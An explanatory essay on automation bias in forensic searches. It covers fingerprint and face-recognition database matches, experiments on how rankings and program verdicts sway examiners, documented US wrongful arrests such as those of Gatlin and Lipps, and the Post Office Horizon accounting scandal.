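Unlike a lie detector, which scores someone already under suspicion, a fingerprint or face search proposes the suspects, usually in order of similarity. An examiner then decides whether any of them is the right person. The examiner could go wrong by trusting the order, or because the search has found a stranger who closely resembles the culprit. There is good evidence for the danger from lookalikes. The evidence that ranking sways examiners is weaker than some later accounts suggest, although people's judgments do shift towards a program's explicit decision on whether two faces match.

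### How a search finds lookalikes

Suppose the investigator finds a fingerprint on the office cash box. Gibb and Riemen (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. An examiner decides whether the print is clear enough to use and compares it with the prints of anyone already under suspicion. If that doesn't identify the source, the examiner uploads it to an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The examiner, the software or both then mark its features, mainly the points where a ridge ends or splits in two. The program looks for stored prints with a similar arrangement of points and returns those with the highest similarity scores. The examiner usually compares the top 10 to 20 with the print from the scene. If none of them matches, the examiner may mark the features differently and search again.

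A similarity score is not the probability that two prints came from the same finger. The program returns its closest candidates even if the person who touched the cash box has never given fingerprints. A larger database is more likely to contain that person, but it also contains more strangers whose prints could fool an examiner. The expected number of these is a simple product:

expected lookalikes = number of wrong prints searched × chance that a wrong print is convincing

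Suppose the chance that any one print is a lookalike is one in a billion. Checking all ten fingers of forty office staff means comparing 400 prints, so the expected number of lookalikes is 0.0000004. In 2004, the FBI's databases held the fingerprints of more than 47 million people, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*. That is about 470 million prints, so the expected number is 0.47, and the chance of finding at least one lookalike is 1 − e^(−0.47), or about 37%.

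Suppose the FBI runs 1,000 such searches, the true source is in the database for half of them, and the search always finds the true source if it is there. In about 312 of the 500 searches where the true source is in the database, the examiner will see the true match and no lookalike. In about 147 of the 500 where it is not, the examiner will see exactly one lookalike. An examiner who finds a single convincing candidate will therefore have the wrong person in 147 of 459 cases, or nearly one in three. The same degree of similarity to a member of the office staff would be almost conclusive.

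The one-in-a-billion figure is only an illustration. The real chance depends on the print, and a smudged print with few clear features will resemble many more fingers. But the calculation shows why an examiner may need more similarity to declare a match from a database search than to declare one with a known suspect. Dror and Wertheim found no guidance on this from the American professional bodies or the dozens of laboratories whose procedures they examined.

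### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators and sent images to the FBI. An FBI examiner, Terry Green, marked seven features on one of the prints and searched three databases. He concluded that the print matched the fourth of 20 candidates from the criminal database, and then stopped comparing it with the other candidates, as was normal in his laboratory. The fourth candidate was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. His prints were on file because police had arrested him as a teenager over a car burglary, but the charge was later dropped.

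A second examiner and a unit chief agreed with Green. On 13 April, the FBI learned that Spanish police had compared the print with Mayfield's and found no match. Two days later, without asking for the reasons, the FBI laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" in its identification. The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May. On 19 May, an independent, court-appointed expert also said the print was Mayfield's. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left jail on 20 May, and the FBI withdrew its identification four days later.

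The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* found that the two men's prints were unusually similar. Ten features in the print from the bag were roughly consistent with both men's fingers in position, direction and the number of ridges between them. Earlier reports of lookalike prints had described no more than eight or nine such features. The search had worked as intended, because its purpose was to find the most similar prints in the database, and Mayfield's was one of them.

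Green's comparison made the resemblance look stronger than it was. He counted 15 matching features, but five of them did not exist on Daoud's finger. After seeing Mayfield's print, Green also changed his reading of five of the seven features he had marked for the search. Four of those five original readings were correct. The Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning, because he was using Mayfield's print to decide what the blurred print from the bag showed. The examiners also explained away differences, including a whole section of the blurred print that did not fit Mayfield's finger, which Green attributed to a separate touch.

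It is less clear that Green trusted the computer too much. Several members of an international panel that reviewed the error thought the power of the search had led him to expect a match. The Office of the Inspector General rejected this explanation. Mayfield was only fourth on the list, and Green had turned down every candidate for this print from two other databases. He had also searched at least seven other prints from Madrid without declaring a match. These facts are good evidence that he was not simply following the ranking, but they don't rule out a weaker influence. An examiner could ignore the order and still feel that a candidate picked from 47 million people was likely to be right.

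The laboratory's examiners did not know Mayfield's religion when they identified him. In the following weeks, they learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody case. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that this contextual information probably made them less willing to reconsider the identification.

Mistakes like this one seem to come mostly from database searches. Ken Smith, a member of the panel, had spent 14 years on a board that investigated complaints about certified fingerprint examiners. He recalled 25 to 30 false identifications, and all but one involved a candidate from a computer search. We can't calculate from this how much riskier searches are, because he did not say how many correct identifications also began with a search.

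A recent test of examiners is more reassuring. In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025), 156 working examiners judged pairs of prints that researchers found by searching the FBI's current system, which produces closer lookalikes than the system Green used. When the prints came from different people, only 0.2% of responses were false identifications, and the researchers found no sign that this rate had risen since an earlier study with the old system. They suggest that laboratories' precautions may be working.

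An examiner with a 0.2% false identification rate who compared 20 wrong candidates per list would make at least one false identification in about 4% of lists (1 − 0.998^20). But one participant made most of the false identifications, so the average does not represent most examiners. No other examiner repeated any of these errors, whereas four experienced examiners made the same mistake about Mayfield. At least two of those four knew that the FBI had already declared a match.

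### Moving the true match up and down the list

Other examiners could follow the ranking even if Green did not. Dror and Wertheim tested this with 23 working fingerprint examiners who did not know they were in an experiment. The examiners compared prints remotely through a website as part of their normal casework, and the researchers mixed the test material into that casework.

The researchers took 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality and searched for each in a database of just over 3,000 people. They kept the top 10 candidates for half the prints and the top 20 for the other half. They made five versions of every list. One left out the true match, and the other four placed it at the top, in second or third place, well down the list, or at the bottom. Different examiners received different versions, and about half the lists they saw contained the true match. They had to judge every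 candidate as a match, an exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200.

Examiners missed the true match in 27.4% of the comparisons where they could have found it, either excluding it or calling it inconclusive. The rate was 26.2% when the match was at the top of the list, 28.3% just below the top, 31.3% well down and 26.3% at the bottom. These differences were small enough to be chance, so position had no clear overall effect on missed matches.

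Examiners spent more time on the true match when it was at the top of the list than when the same print was anywhere else. They also missed more matches in quick comparisons, especially when the match was lower on the list. Position mattered less when they took their time. This fits the idea that examiners expect little from the lower candidates and hurry through them. But the examiners decided how long to look, and one who thinks two prints are obviously different will stop early. As Dror and Wertheim acknowledge, the link between time and errors does not prove that haste caused the errors.

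Examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of candidates in the first two positions. In some lists, an examiner had declared more than one match, although only one could be right. The researchers thought these were probably clerical slips, such as clicking the wrong button. Excluding them left 12 false identifications, which still clustered near the top, but in the longer lists the clustering was no longer statistically significant.

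This clustering is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. The researchers moved only the true match and left the wrong candidates in the program's order of similarity, so those near the top probably looked more like the crime-scene print. Dror and Wertheim reply that examiners sometimes chose a wrong candidate near the top when the true match was further down the same list. They argue that if similarity were the cause, false identifications would occur only in lists without the true match. That doesn't follow, because the examiners judged each candidate separately and missed more than a quarter of the true matches, so a close lookalike could fool them whether or not the right print was also in the list.

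In two further experiments with new prints, the researchers stretched or compressed the range of similarity scores and shuffled some of the lists, so that a candidate's rank and score no longer reflected how similar it was.

| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researchers changed | Position of the true match | Scores, and the order of some lists | Scores, order and position of the true match |
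| Comparisons | 55,200 | 55,200 | 55,220 |
| True matches missed | 502 of 1,832 (27%) | 304 of 1,224 (25%) | 285 of 1,832 (16%) |
| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |

Changing the range of scores had no overall effect on missed matches in either experiment. In the second experiment, examiners missed more true matches when the lists were shuffled, and false identifications again clustered at the top of the list. This is better evidence that rank matters, because the top candidate in a shuffled list is not usually the most similar one. But the researchers analysed the shuffled and unshuffled lists together, so some of the clustering could reflect real similarity.

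The third experiment did not replicate the main findings of the first. The true match's position on the list affected neither how often examiners missed it nor how long they spent on it. Longer comparisons went with more misses when the match was lower on the list, which reversed the pattern in the first experiment. Because this relationship changed direction between experiments, it may not be real, or it may depend on details nobody has identified.

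Later summaries simplify the findings. Stewart and Kukucka, citing the journal version of this research, write that the researchers randomised the order of the results and that examiners more often declared the top print a match, whether or not it was. But in the first experiment, the researchers moved only the true match, and examiners recognised it as often at the bottom as at the top. Examiners favoured the top candidate only in their false identifications, which were few and had another plausible explanation.

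The number of errors matters even without a ranking effect. Examiners made twelve false identifications in 3,680 lists, or about one in 300, and the database contained only about 3,000 people. A national database would have supplied closer lookalikes. Missed matches were far more common, though the researchers had deliberately avoided clear prints. In these cases the program had listed the right person and the examiner failed to recognise the match, so they are not necessarily the omission errors associated with automation bias.

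### Error rates in face searches

Examiners do much worse with faces. White, Dunn and colleagues, in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), tested staff of the Australian passport office, who use face searches to catch people applying for a passport under a false name. Each test showed an applicant's photograph with eight faces that a commercial program had picked from more than a million passport pictures. In half the tests, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older picture of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant was not among the eight.

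Seven specialist facial examiners were right 69% of the time. Twenty-four passport officers, who check face-search results as one of many duties, were right 48% of the time, the same as a group of 48 students and other untrained people. Passport officers who had been in the job longer did no better, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The examiners' average is imprecise because there were only seven of them. It also isn't clear whether training made them better or people already good at the task became examiners.

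The specialists did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. They overlooked the applicant about as often as everyone else did. In a police search, they would therefore be less likely to accuse an innocent person, but would still overlook a guilty one about as often as others would.

Ranking can't explain these errors, because the researchers had shuffled the faces. Some of the errors probably occurred because the lookalikes closely resembled the applicant. In an earlier study, people chose from ten faces that researchers had selected by hand, and they were wrong about 30% of the time. The passport photographs were harder partly because years had passed between them, nearly ten on average for adults. But participants also did badly when the applicant was not among the faces, and ageing should make no difference there. White and colleagues conclude that the program's faces were more confusing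 because it had searched a much larger collection.

The test was unrealistic because half of its lists contained the applicant, while one estimate puts fraudulent passport applications at about one in 400. Other research suggests that people become worse at spotting what they rarely see, so passport officers may miss more in their daily work. But a forensic examiner would spend much longer than 18 seconds on a face in a criminal case.

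Many people who run face searches for the police are not specialists. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. False matches have led to wrongful arrests.

### Confidence scores and criminal records

In both simulated face searches mentioned earlier, Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 American adults a security camera picture and three possible matches, all of whom were presumably innocent. In the score task, the researchers randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three faces.

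Participants rated similarity on a scale from 1 to 7. The face with a score of 98 averaged 4.21, the face with 90 averaged 3.58, and the face with 84 averaged 3.20. But the scores had no visible effect on whom participants accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 35% chose the face with the highest score, 32% the middle one and 34% the lowest.

Participants may have treated all three scores as high. A real list could include one candidate at 98 and another at 40, and a gap that large might well affect the choice. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect: the 95% confidence interval for the top face runs from about 26% to 43%.

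The other task replaced the scores with biographical details, again assigned at random. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison when this crime took place, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Among the 84 people who picked someone, 51% chose the man with the convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison and 23% the man who had served in the Coast Guard. The effect on similarity ratings was weaker: the man with the convictions averaged 3.53, against 3.22 and 3.14 for the others, and the overall difference just missed statistical significance.

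A criminal record may be a legitimate reason to investigate someone, but it isn't evidence of whether two photographs show the same face. If the record influences the face match, an investigator who then weighs both will count the record twice.

Choosing the man in prison is odder, since he could not have committed the crime. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that some participants noticed the word "prison" but missed the date. That is plausible, because only 21 of the 149 passed a memory check on the information they had seen. The researchers had planned to exclude those who failed, but so many did that they kept everyone. They argue that inattention usually weakens such effects, so attentive people might show larger ones.

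The experiment doesn't show that biographical details bias people more than scores do. All the faces in the score task were white and all those in the biography task were black, while most participants were white. People generally find it harder to match faces of another race, and hard judgements are easier to bias. No professional examiners took part, and each participant did each task only once, so nobody could learn how reliable the scores were. The right person was never on the list, so the experiment also can't show whether a useful score would have helped people find him.

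### When the program gives a verdict

Some systems, such as those at automated passport gates, classify two faces as the same person or different people, whereas a ranked list leaves that decision to the examiner. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces with on-screen labels that marked them as the same person, different people or unresolved. In all three experiments, accuracy fell when the label was wrong. According to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, this happened even though the researchers had asked participants to disregard the labels.

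Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded people's judgments before and after they saw the program's answer. The 129 participants, all members of the public, viewed 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. The researchers told them truthfully that the program would be right 92.3% of the time, which meant six wrong answers out of 78.

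The program's verdicts made people more accurate overall, especially when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. But when the verdict was wrong, their final answers were less accurate than their first ones, no matter how long they had looked. On average, they were also less accurate than the program alone, so they were rejecting some of its correct verdicts as well as accepting wrong ones.

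The faces disappeared before participants gave their first answer, and participants could not look again after learning that the program disagreed, whereas fingerprint and face examiners normally can. Participants who were unsure also had good reason to defer to a program with a known accuracy of 92.3%. They had trouble picking out the program's mistakes, but a second look might have helped. A first version of the experiment, with easier faces, produced a similar pattern that was not statistically significant.

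People also seem to rely more on the program when the faces are harder to compare. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the program's verdict shifted people's judgements further when the faces were covered by surgical masks. Blurred or partly hidden faces from security cameras could have the same effect, and the program's verdict may also be less reliable for those images.

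The format of the program's answer makes some difference. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, gave people the real output of a program that got every pair in the test right. Some saw its similarity score and others saw only its verdict. The two groups were equally accurate, but those who saw only the verdict were more inclined to declare a match and were overconfident about difficult pairs. No participant got every pair right, although they could have by always agreeing with the program.

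Some of this influence has little to do with machines. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes an experiment by Howard and colleagues in which made-up answers from another person also biased people's face matching. The examiner who verified Green's identification of Mayfield similarly knew before he started that a colleague had already found a match.

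## How have false matches and alerts led to wrongful arrests?

Brandon Mayfield spent two weeks in jail because of a wrong fingerprint match. Police have since jailed several innocent Americans for months because of face searches. Typically, a program found faces that resembled a picture of the suspect, and police arrested one of those people without finding other evidence connecting them to the crime. By November 2026, at least 16 such arrests were publicly known. Two of these cases, Christopher Gatlin's in Missouri and Angela Lipps's in Tennessee, are documented well enough to follow from the first picture to the release.

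### Christopher Gatlin

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025), an investigation of police face searches, reports that two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform near St Louis in December 2020. Feldman suffered a brain injury and told police that he remembered almost nothing. A detective, Matthew Shute, studied blurry video from a camera on a parked bus and asked around at homeless shelters, but could not identify the attackers.

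Months later, Shute uploaded a still from the video to a program that searches more than 250,000 mug shots from the St Louis area. A hood and a surgical mask hid part of the attacker's face. According to the program's manual, an image "needs to be high quality" to produce accurate candidates. The search returned several people, and Shute built a case against one of them, Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent link to the platform and no history of violence. He was in the database because of traffic violations and a burglary charge that prosecutors had dropped.

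On 9 August 2021, officers showed Feldman photographs of six men, including Gatlin. Feldman discarded them one by one until two were left. He then put Gatlin's picture on the discard pile and pointed to the other man, saying, "I want to say it's him". The detectives did not immediately accept this, and Feldman brought Gatlin's picture back, saying he wasn't sure. A second detective, Matthew Welle, told him to think about the attacker's complexion and hair and to imagine both men in a stocking cap. Feldman picked Gatlin. Welle said "Okay!" and had him circle and sign the photograph.

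By the time Feldman pointed to the other man, the detectives were already treating the lead as a conclusion. If they had still been testing whether Gatlin was the attacker, they would have recorded that choice as evidence against their theory, or decided that a witness with no memory of the attack couldn't help them. They had learned nothing since the search that implicated Gatlin, but they continued until Feldman chose him.

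Police arrested Gatlin five days later. Their complaint said that he "has been identified" but did not explain how. He thought he had been at home with his family on the day of the attack, but eight months had passed and he could not prove it. He could not pay a $75,000 bond and spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor during a conditional release.

Gatlin's lawyer obtained the video of the line-up only after an officer mentioned it while testifying before trial. A judge watched it in February 2024 and immediately ruled that the identification could not be used. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next month. Shute told Gatlin's lawyer in court that he did not believe this was a reliable way to identify a suspect.

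Trust in the software may not fully explain what the detectives did. The judge thought one of them had been "over zealous" to solve the crime, and after eight months without a suspect, they might have pursued a name from an anonymous caller just as eagerly. But the program could supply Gatlin's name from a picture of half a face, without anyone who knew of him having to come forward.

### Why a line-up may not confirm a match

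A line-up may be less independent as evidence than it appears, because the program chose its candidate for his resemblance to the person in the picture, and a witness may choose him for the same reason. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies mistaken identifications, told the Washington Post that the candidate may look so much like the culprit that many people could not tell them apart, so "of course they're going to pick him."

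Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that the candidate is guilty before the line-up, and that witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 60%. If the innocent suspect is a close lookalike whom witnesses pick 50% of the time, being picked raises it only to 23%. The police would have the same signed photograph in both cases and might well give it the same weight.

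In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to line-ups built around a face-search result. Both work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of the people arrested and wants a ban on police use of the technology.

Gatlin's line-up had a different fault. Feldman first chose the other man, so Gatlin's resemblance to the attacker probably didn't mislead him. The detectives had brought in a third officer to run the line-up impartially, but the judge found that Welle had suggested which photograph showed their suspect. Preventing such hints would not solve the problem Wells describes, because the lookalike would still be in the line-up.

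An officer who compares the two faces is also responding to the resemblance that the program found. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a trained examiner picked him from hundreds of photographs that the software had returned. She later testified about the features that had persuaded her, including his lips, cheeks and facial hair growth.

### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks in the Fargo area of North Dakota. Police in West Fargo, a separate city, were investigating a similar fraud. They ran the photograph on a fake card through Clearview AI, a program that searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. Sottile reports in *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* that West Fargo police described the result as a potential suspect with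 features like those of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee.

West Fargo police shared the result with Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also used surveillance photographs of the woman in the bank. In MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), the chief, Dave Zibolski, explains that this mattered because a person who uses a fake card is not necessarily the person pictured on it. Even a correct match to the card's photograph could therefore have led police to the wrong woman.

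A Fargo detective then looked at Lipps's social media accounts and driving licence photograph, and wrote that she appeared to be the suspect because of her facial features, body type, and hairstyle and colour. The broadcaster WDAY reported this after obtaining the police file, and the forum user rainwall reposted its report. In her lawsuit, Lipps alleges that her build, face and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

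This comparison led investigators to treat the lead as a conclusion. On 1 July, a judge signed a warrant for Lipps's arrest. Her lawyers say the police knew she lived in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, but the lawyers have found no sign that anyone checked whether she had been in North Dakota. West Fargo police also had the search result, but did not seek charges against anyone because they did not have enough evidence.

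US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was looking after four young children. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. The false match may not account for all of this time, because Tennessee authorities were also dealing with alleged probation violations from an unrelated case.

Fargo police first interviewed Lipps on 19 December, after her lawyer had obtained her bank records. The records showed her depositing Social Security cheques and buying cigarettes and pizza in Tennessee at around the times of the frauds. She left jail on Christmas Eve, 163 days after her arrest. By then she had lost her home, her car and her dog. The purchases were on record before the judge signed the warrant, so a check in June could have prevented her arrest.

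Zibolski first defended the investigation, saying in WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation* that his officers had taken steps besides the face search, but he would not describe them. After learning that West Fargo police had searched only the card, he acknowledged errors at a press conference on 24 March 2026. WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* quotes him saying that West Fargo had "made that identification of Ms. Lipps", then correcting himself: "It's not an identification, it's a potential suspect". A state intelligence centre has since searched the surveillance photographs and suggested other possible suspects.

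Prosecutors dismissed the charges but can file them again. In A&E's *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), Fargo's interim chief conceded the investigation "could have been more complete" but said new charges remained possible. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies all her allegations and wants the case dismissed.

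The legal scholar Vagle, in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, uses the Lipps case to argue that police let software replace their own judgement, but this explains at most half of what went wrong. The detective did use his own judgement when he compared the pictures, and his mistake about which photographs West Fargo had searched was a failure of communication. Not looking for evidence of where Lipps had been seems more like weak automation bias, a failure to check.

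Lipps's lawyer told A&E that the police should at least have shown her photograph to witnesses in a line-up. By Wells's reasoning, a line-up could have made matters worse if she resembled the woman in the bank. Her bank records were a much better test because they did not depend on her appearance.

### Skipped checks and growing certainty

Police have arrested other people on as little evidence as they had against Gatlin and Lipps. The Washington Post identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. Records from 23 departments were detailed enough to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own rules. A single case was enough to put a department among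 the 15, so these figures don't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence.

The newspaper also examined eight wrongful arrests. According to the summary in *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025), police failed to check alibis in six of the cases, failed to collect key evidence in five, ignored physical differences in three and ignored contradictory evidence in two. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant.

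Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks for a robbery in 2019 after a face match. According to the Washington Post, fingerprints and DNA from the scene pointed to someone else, but Yu and Wessler write that the police did not wait for the results of those tests. This was strong automation bias if the police had the results and still trusted the face match, and the weak form if they had not seen them.

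Some officers described search results as certain, although a list of similar faces cannot justify that. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match", and another said that the software had helped police to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

A result can also seem more certain as people pass it on. In 2026, the Washington Post reported that Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, had spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. According to Yu and Wessler, a bank investigator emailed a picture of the suspect to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told police in one county that face-recognition software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties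 heard only that someone had "recognized" the suspect as Williams, who was already a suspect in the first county.

By then, the original search result was being treated as an identification supported by another police investigation, although nobody had found any new evidence. In The Daily Record's *‘That wasn’t me’* (2026), a reprint of the newspaper's story, an officer tells the handcuffed Williams, "It's very obvious it's you". She had earlier convictions for writing bad cheques, which may have made the match seem more plausible.

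Police hid the source of the match more completely in the case of Randal Quran Reid, who was arrested in Georgia for thefts in Louisiana. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a detective's sworn statement attributed the identification to "a credible source" and did not mention software. A detective in another city then used the same identification to get a second warrant. A judge who reads such a statement has no reason to ask how good the picture was or how many other candidates the software returned.

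### The Baltimore County alert

False alerts from other systems can bring police to someone within minutes. In 2025, an AI security system at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty Doritos bag as a possible gun. Armed police handcuffed and searched him. Sottile mentions the incident only briefly and does not report whether anyone reviewed the alert first or what the officers heard about it.

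Without those details, we cannot tell whether this was automation bias. A reviewer who looked at the picture and accepted the alert would have made a commission error. If a reviewer had rejected the alert but the officers were never told, the error would have been in communication, as in Fargo, where detectives misunderstood which photographs the search had used. The officers also had far less time than the detectives in the Gatlin and Lipps cases, and people could have died if they had ignored a real gun.

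### Is the software or the police work to blame?

People who blame the software point to its uneven error rates. In federal tests in 2019, some programs were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people than they were to misidentify white men. Seven of the eight people in the Washington Post's 2025 investigation are Black. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* finds that programs have since become much more accurate, but differences between groups remain. Accuracy is also lower, and harder to measure, with surveillance images than with clear photographs of cooperative people.

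The makeup of mug-shot databases, as well as uneven software errors, may help explain why so many of the people wrongly arrested are Black. Lazzaro cites a 2020 ACLU study that found Black people are overrepresented in these databases because police arrest them more often for minor crimes. A search would therefore return more innocent Black people even if the program had the same error rates for everyone. The known cases can't show how much each cause contributes, because nobody has published the number of searches by race.

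Others blame the police. This is the argument of *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics*, in the trade publication Biometric Update. Clearview AI similarly told A&E that its program provides leads and does not make identifications. The company has an interest in saying so, but the case of Jason Vernau supports the argument. Miami police arrested him in 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque after a face search correctly identified him in a bank's video. He had been cashing a genuine cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent the police the wrong clip. Checking the time of the transaction would have cleared him.

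In the Lipps case, two police departments had the same search result and only one sought a warrant, which suggests that a bad match does not inevitably lead to a wrongful arrest. Gatlin's case is harder to blame on a missing check, because he had no alibi that police could have confirmed and the only witness's memory was unreliable. The best protection would have been for police to reject the picture before running the search, or to drop the lead when nothing else supported it.

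The police are only partly to blame, because face searches, like fingerprint searches, can return possible suspects even when the culprit isn't in the database. Better software would produce fewer false leads, but it could not find a person whose photograph is missing. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Sottile that such failures are usually "a technology and people problem". The known cases support him, although the skipped checks were usually easier to fix than the technology.

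### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

In January 2025, The Washington Post knew of eight wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine by March 2026, and Yu and Wessler listed 14 in April 2026. All 14 had taken place by August 2025, so the longer list does not reflect a sudden rise in arrests. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in June 2021, so a case can take almost five years to become widely known.

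The list of 14 leaves out Vernau, presumably because the software identified him correctly. It also omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. These two men bring the total to at least 16 by November 2026.

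The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher. An earlier Washington Post investigation, *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations in 15 states and found that authorities routinely failed to tell defendants about the software. Defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about, and innocent people who plead guilty may never appear on any list of wrongful arrests.

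No one can calculate an error rate from the known wrongful arrests, because the total number of searches is not public. New York police made 2,878 arrests that resulted from face recognition in the first five years they used it. If 1% of those arrests were of the wrong person, there would be about 29 wrongful arrests in one city, more than the known total for the whole country; at 0.1%, there would be about three. The public list includes only one arrest by New York police, from 2025, but so little is disclosed that we can't tell from the list which figure is closer.

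The list also can't show how well checking works. If a detective gets a false match, looks at the person's bank records and drops the lead, the case never becomes a wrongful arrest and nobody counts it.

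## Do courts test machine readings before relying on them?

Prosecutors dropped the cases against Christopher Gatlin and Angela Lipps before trial, so no jury weighed the facial recognition searches that led to their arrests. When a machine measurement reaches court, a judge can require proof that the machine works and exclude the result if there is none. Courts use this power unevenly. English law presumes that a computer is working unless someone produces evidence that it isn't. A Massachusetts judge examined a breath-testing device at length but still accepted results that he later had to exclude.

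### Horizon's missing money

In the late 1990s, the British Post Office began putting an accounting system called Horizon, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, into its branches. Sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon worked out how much cash the branch should hold. The sub-postmaster then counted the cash:

shortfall = cash that Horizon expected − cash in the branch

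A mistake in either number can produce a shortfall. Suppose a van delivers £2,000 in notes and the software records the delivery twice. The branch now has £2,000 less than Horizon expects, and recounting the till won't explain the difference. Horizon would show the same shortfall if someone had stolen £2,000.

The Post Office held sub-postmasters liable for shortfalls and prosecuted many of them itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. A shortfall reported by its Horizon software is weak evidence of theft even if the software rarely fails. Suppose that a network has 10,000 branches, that 20 sub-postmasters steal in a given year, and that a bug creates a false shortfall in 0.5% of the honest branches. Investigators will see about 70 shortfalls, and 50 of them will come from the bug. If they accuse everyone with a shortfall, only 29% of the accused will be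 thieves, even though the software was right about 99.5% of the honest branches.

The rise in convictions should have worried somebody. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports more than 900 between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years. Most of those 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than fifty. Horizon might have been exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, or showing thefts that never happened. Anyone who trusted the software could have taken the rise as proof that it worked.

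The official inquiry's count is slightly higher, at about 1,000 people prosecuted and convicted, according to The Independent. Only 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, so courts convicted roughly 95% of those prosecuted. Parliament quashed convictions in bulk through an Act that became law on 24 May 2024.

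In the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Final Report Volume 1* (2025), Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, finds that both the original Horizon software and its replacement, Horizon Online, had bugs that sometimes showed "illusory" gains and losses. He is also satisfied that a number of Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew this about Horizon Online. The Post Office Project quotes a similar finding about the original version, that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that it could make errors.

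People who knew about the bugs and kept quiet were hiding a fault, not showing automation bias. The term better describes investigators, lawyers and jurors who never saw the error reports and took the shortfall as a fact. It is still unclear how many people belong in each group. By July 2026 the inquiry had published only this first volume, which concentrates on the harm to sub-postmasters and their compensation. Williams has left the evidence about who knew what to a later volume.

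### The presumption that computers work

In England and Wales, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a party relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, considered this test impractical and poor at catching the errors that mattered. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

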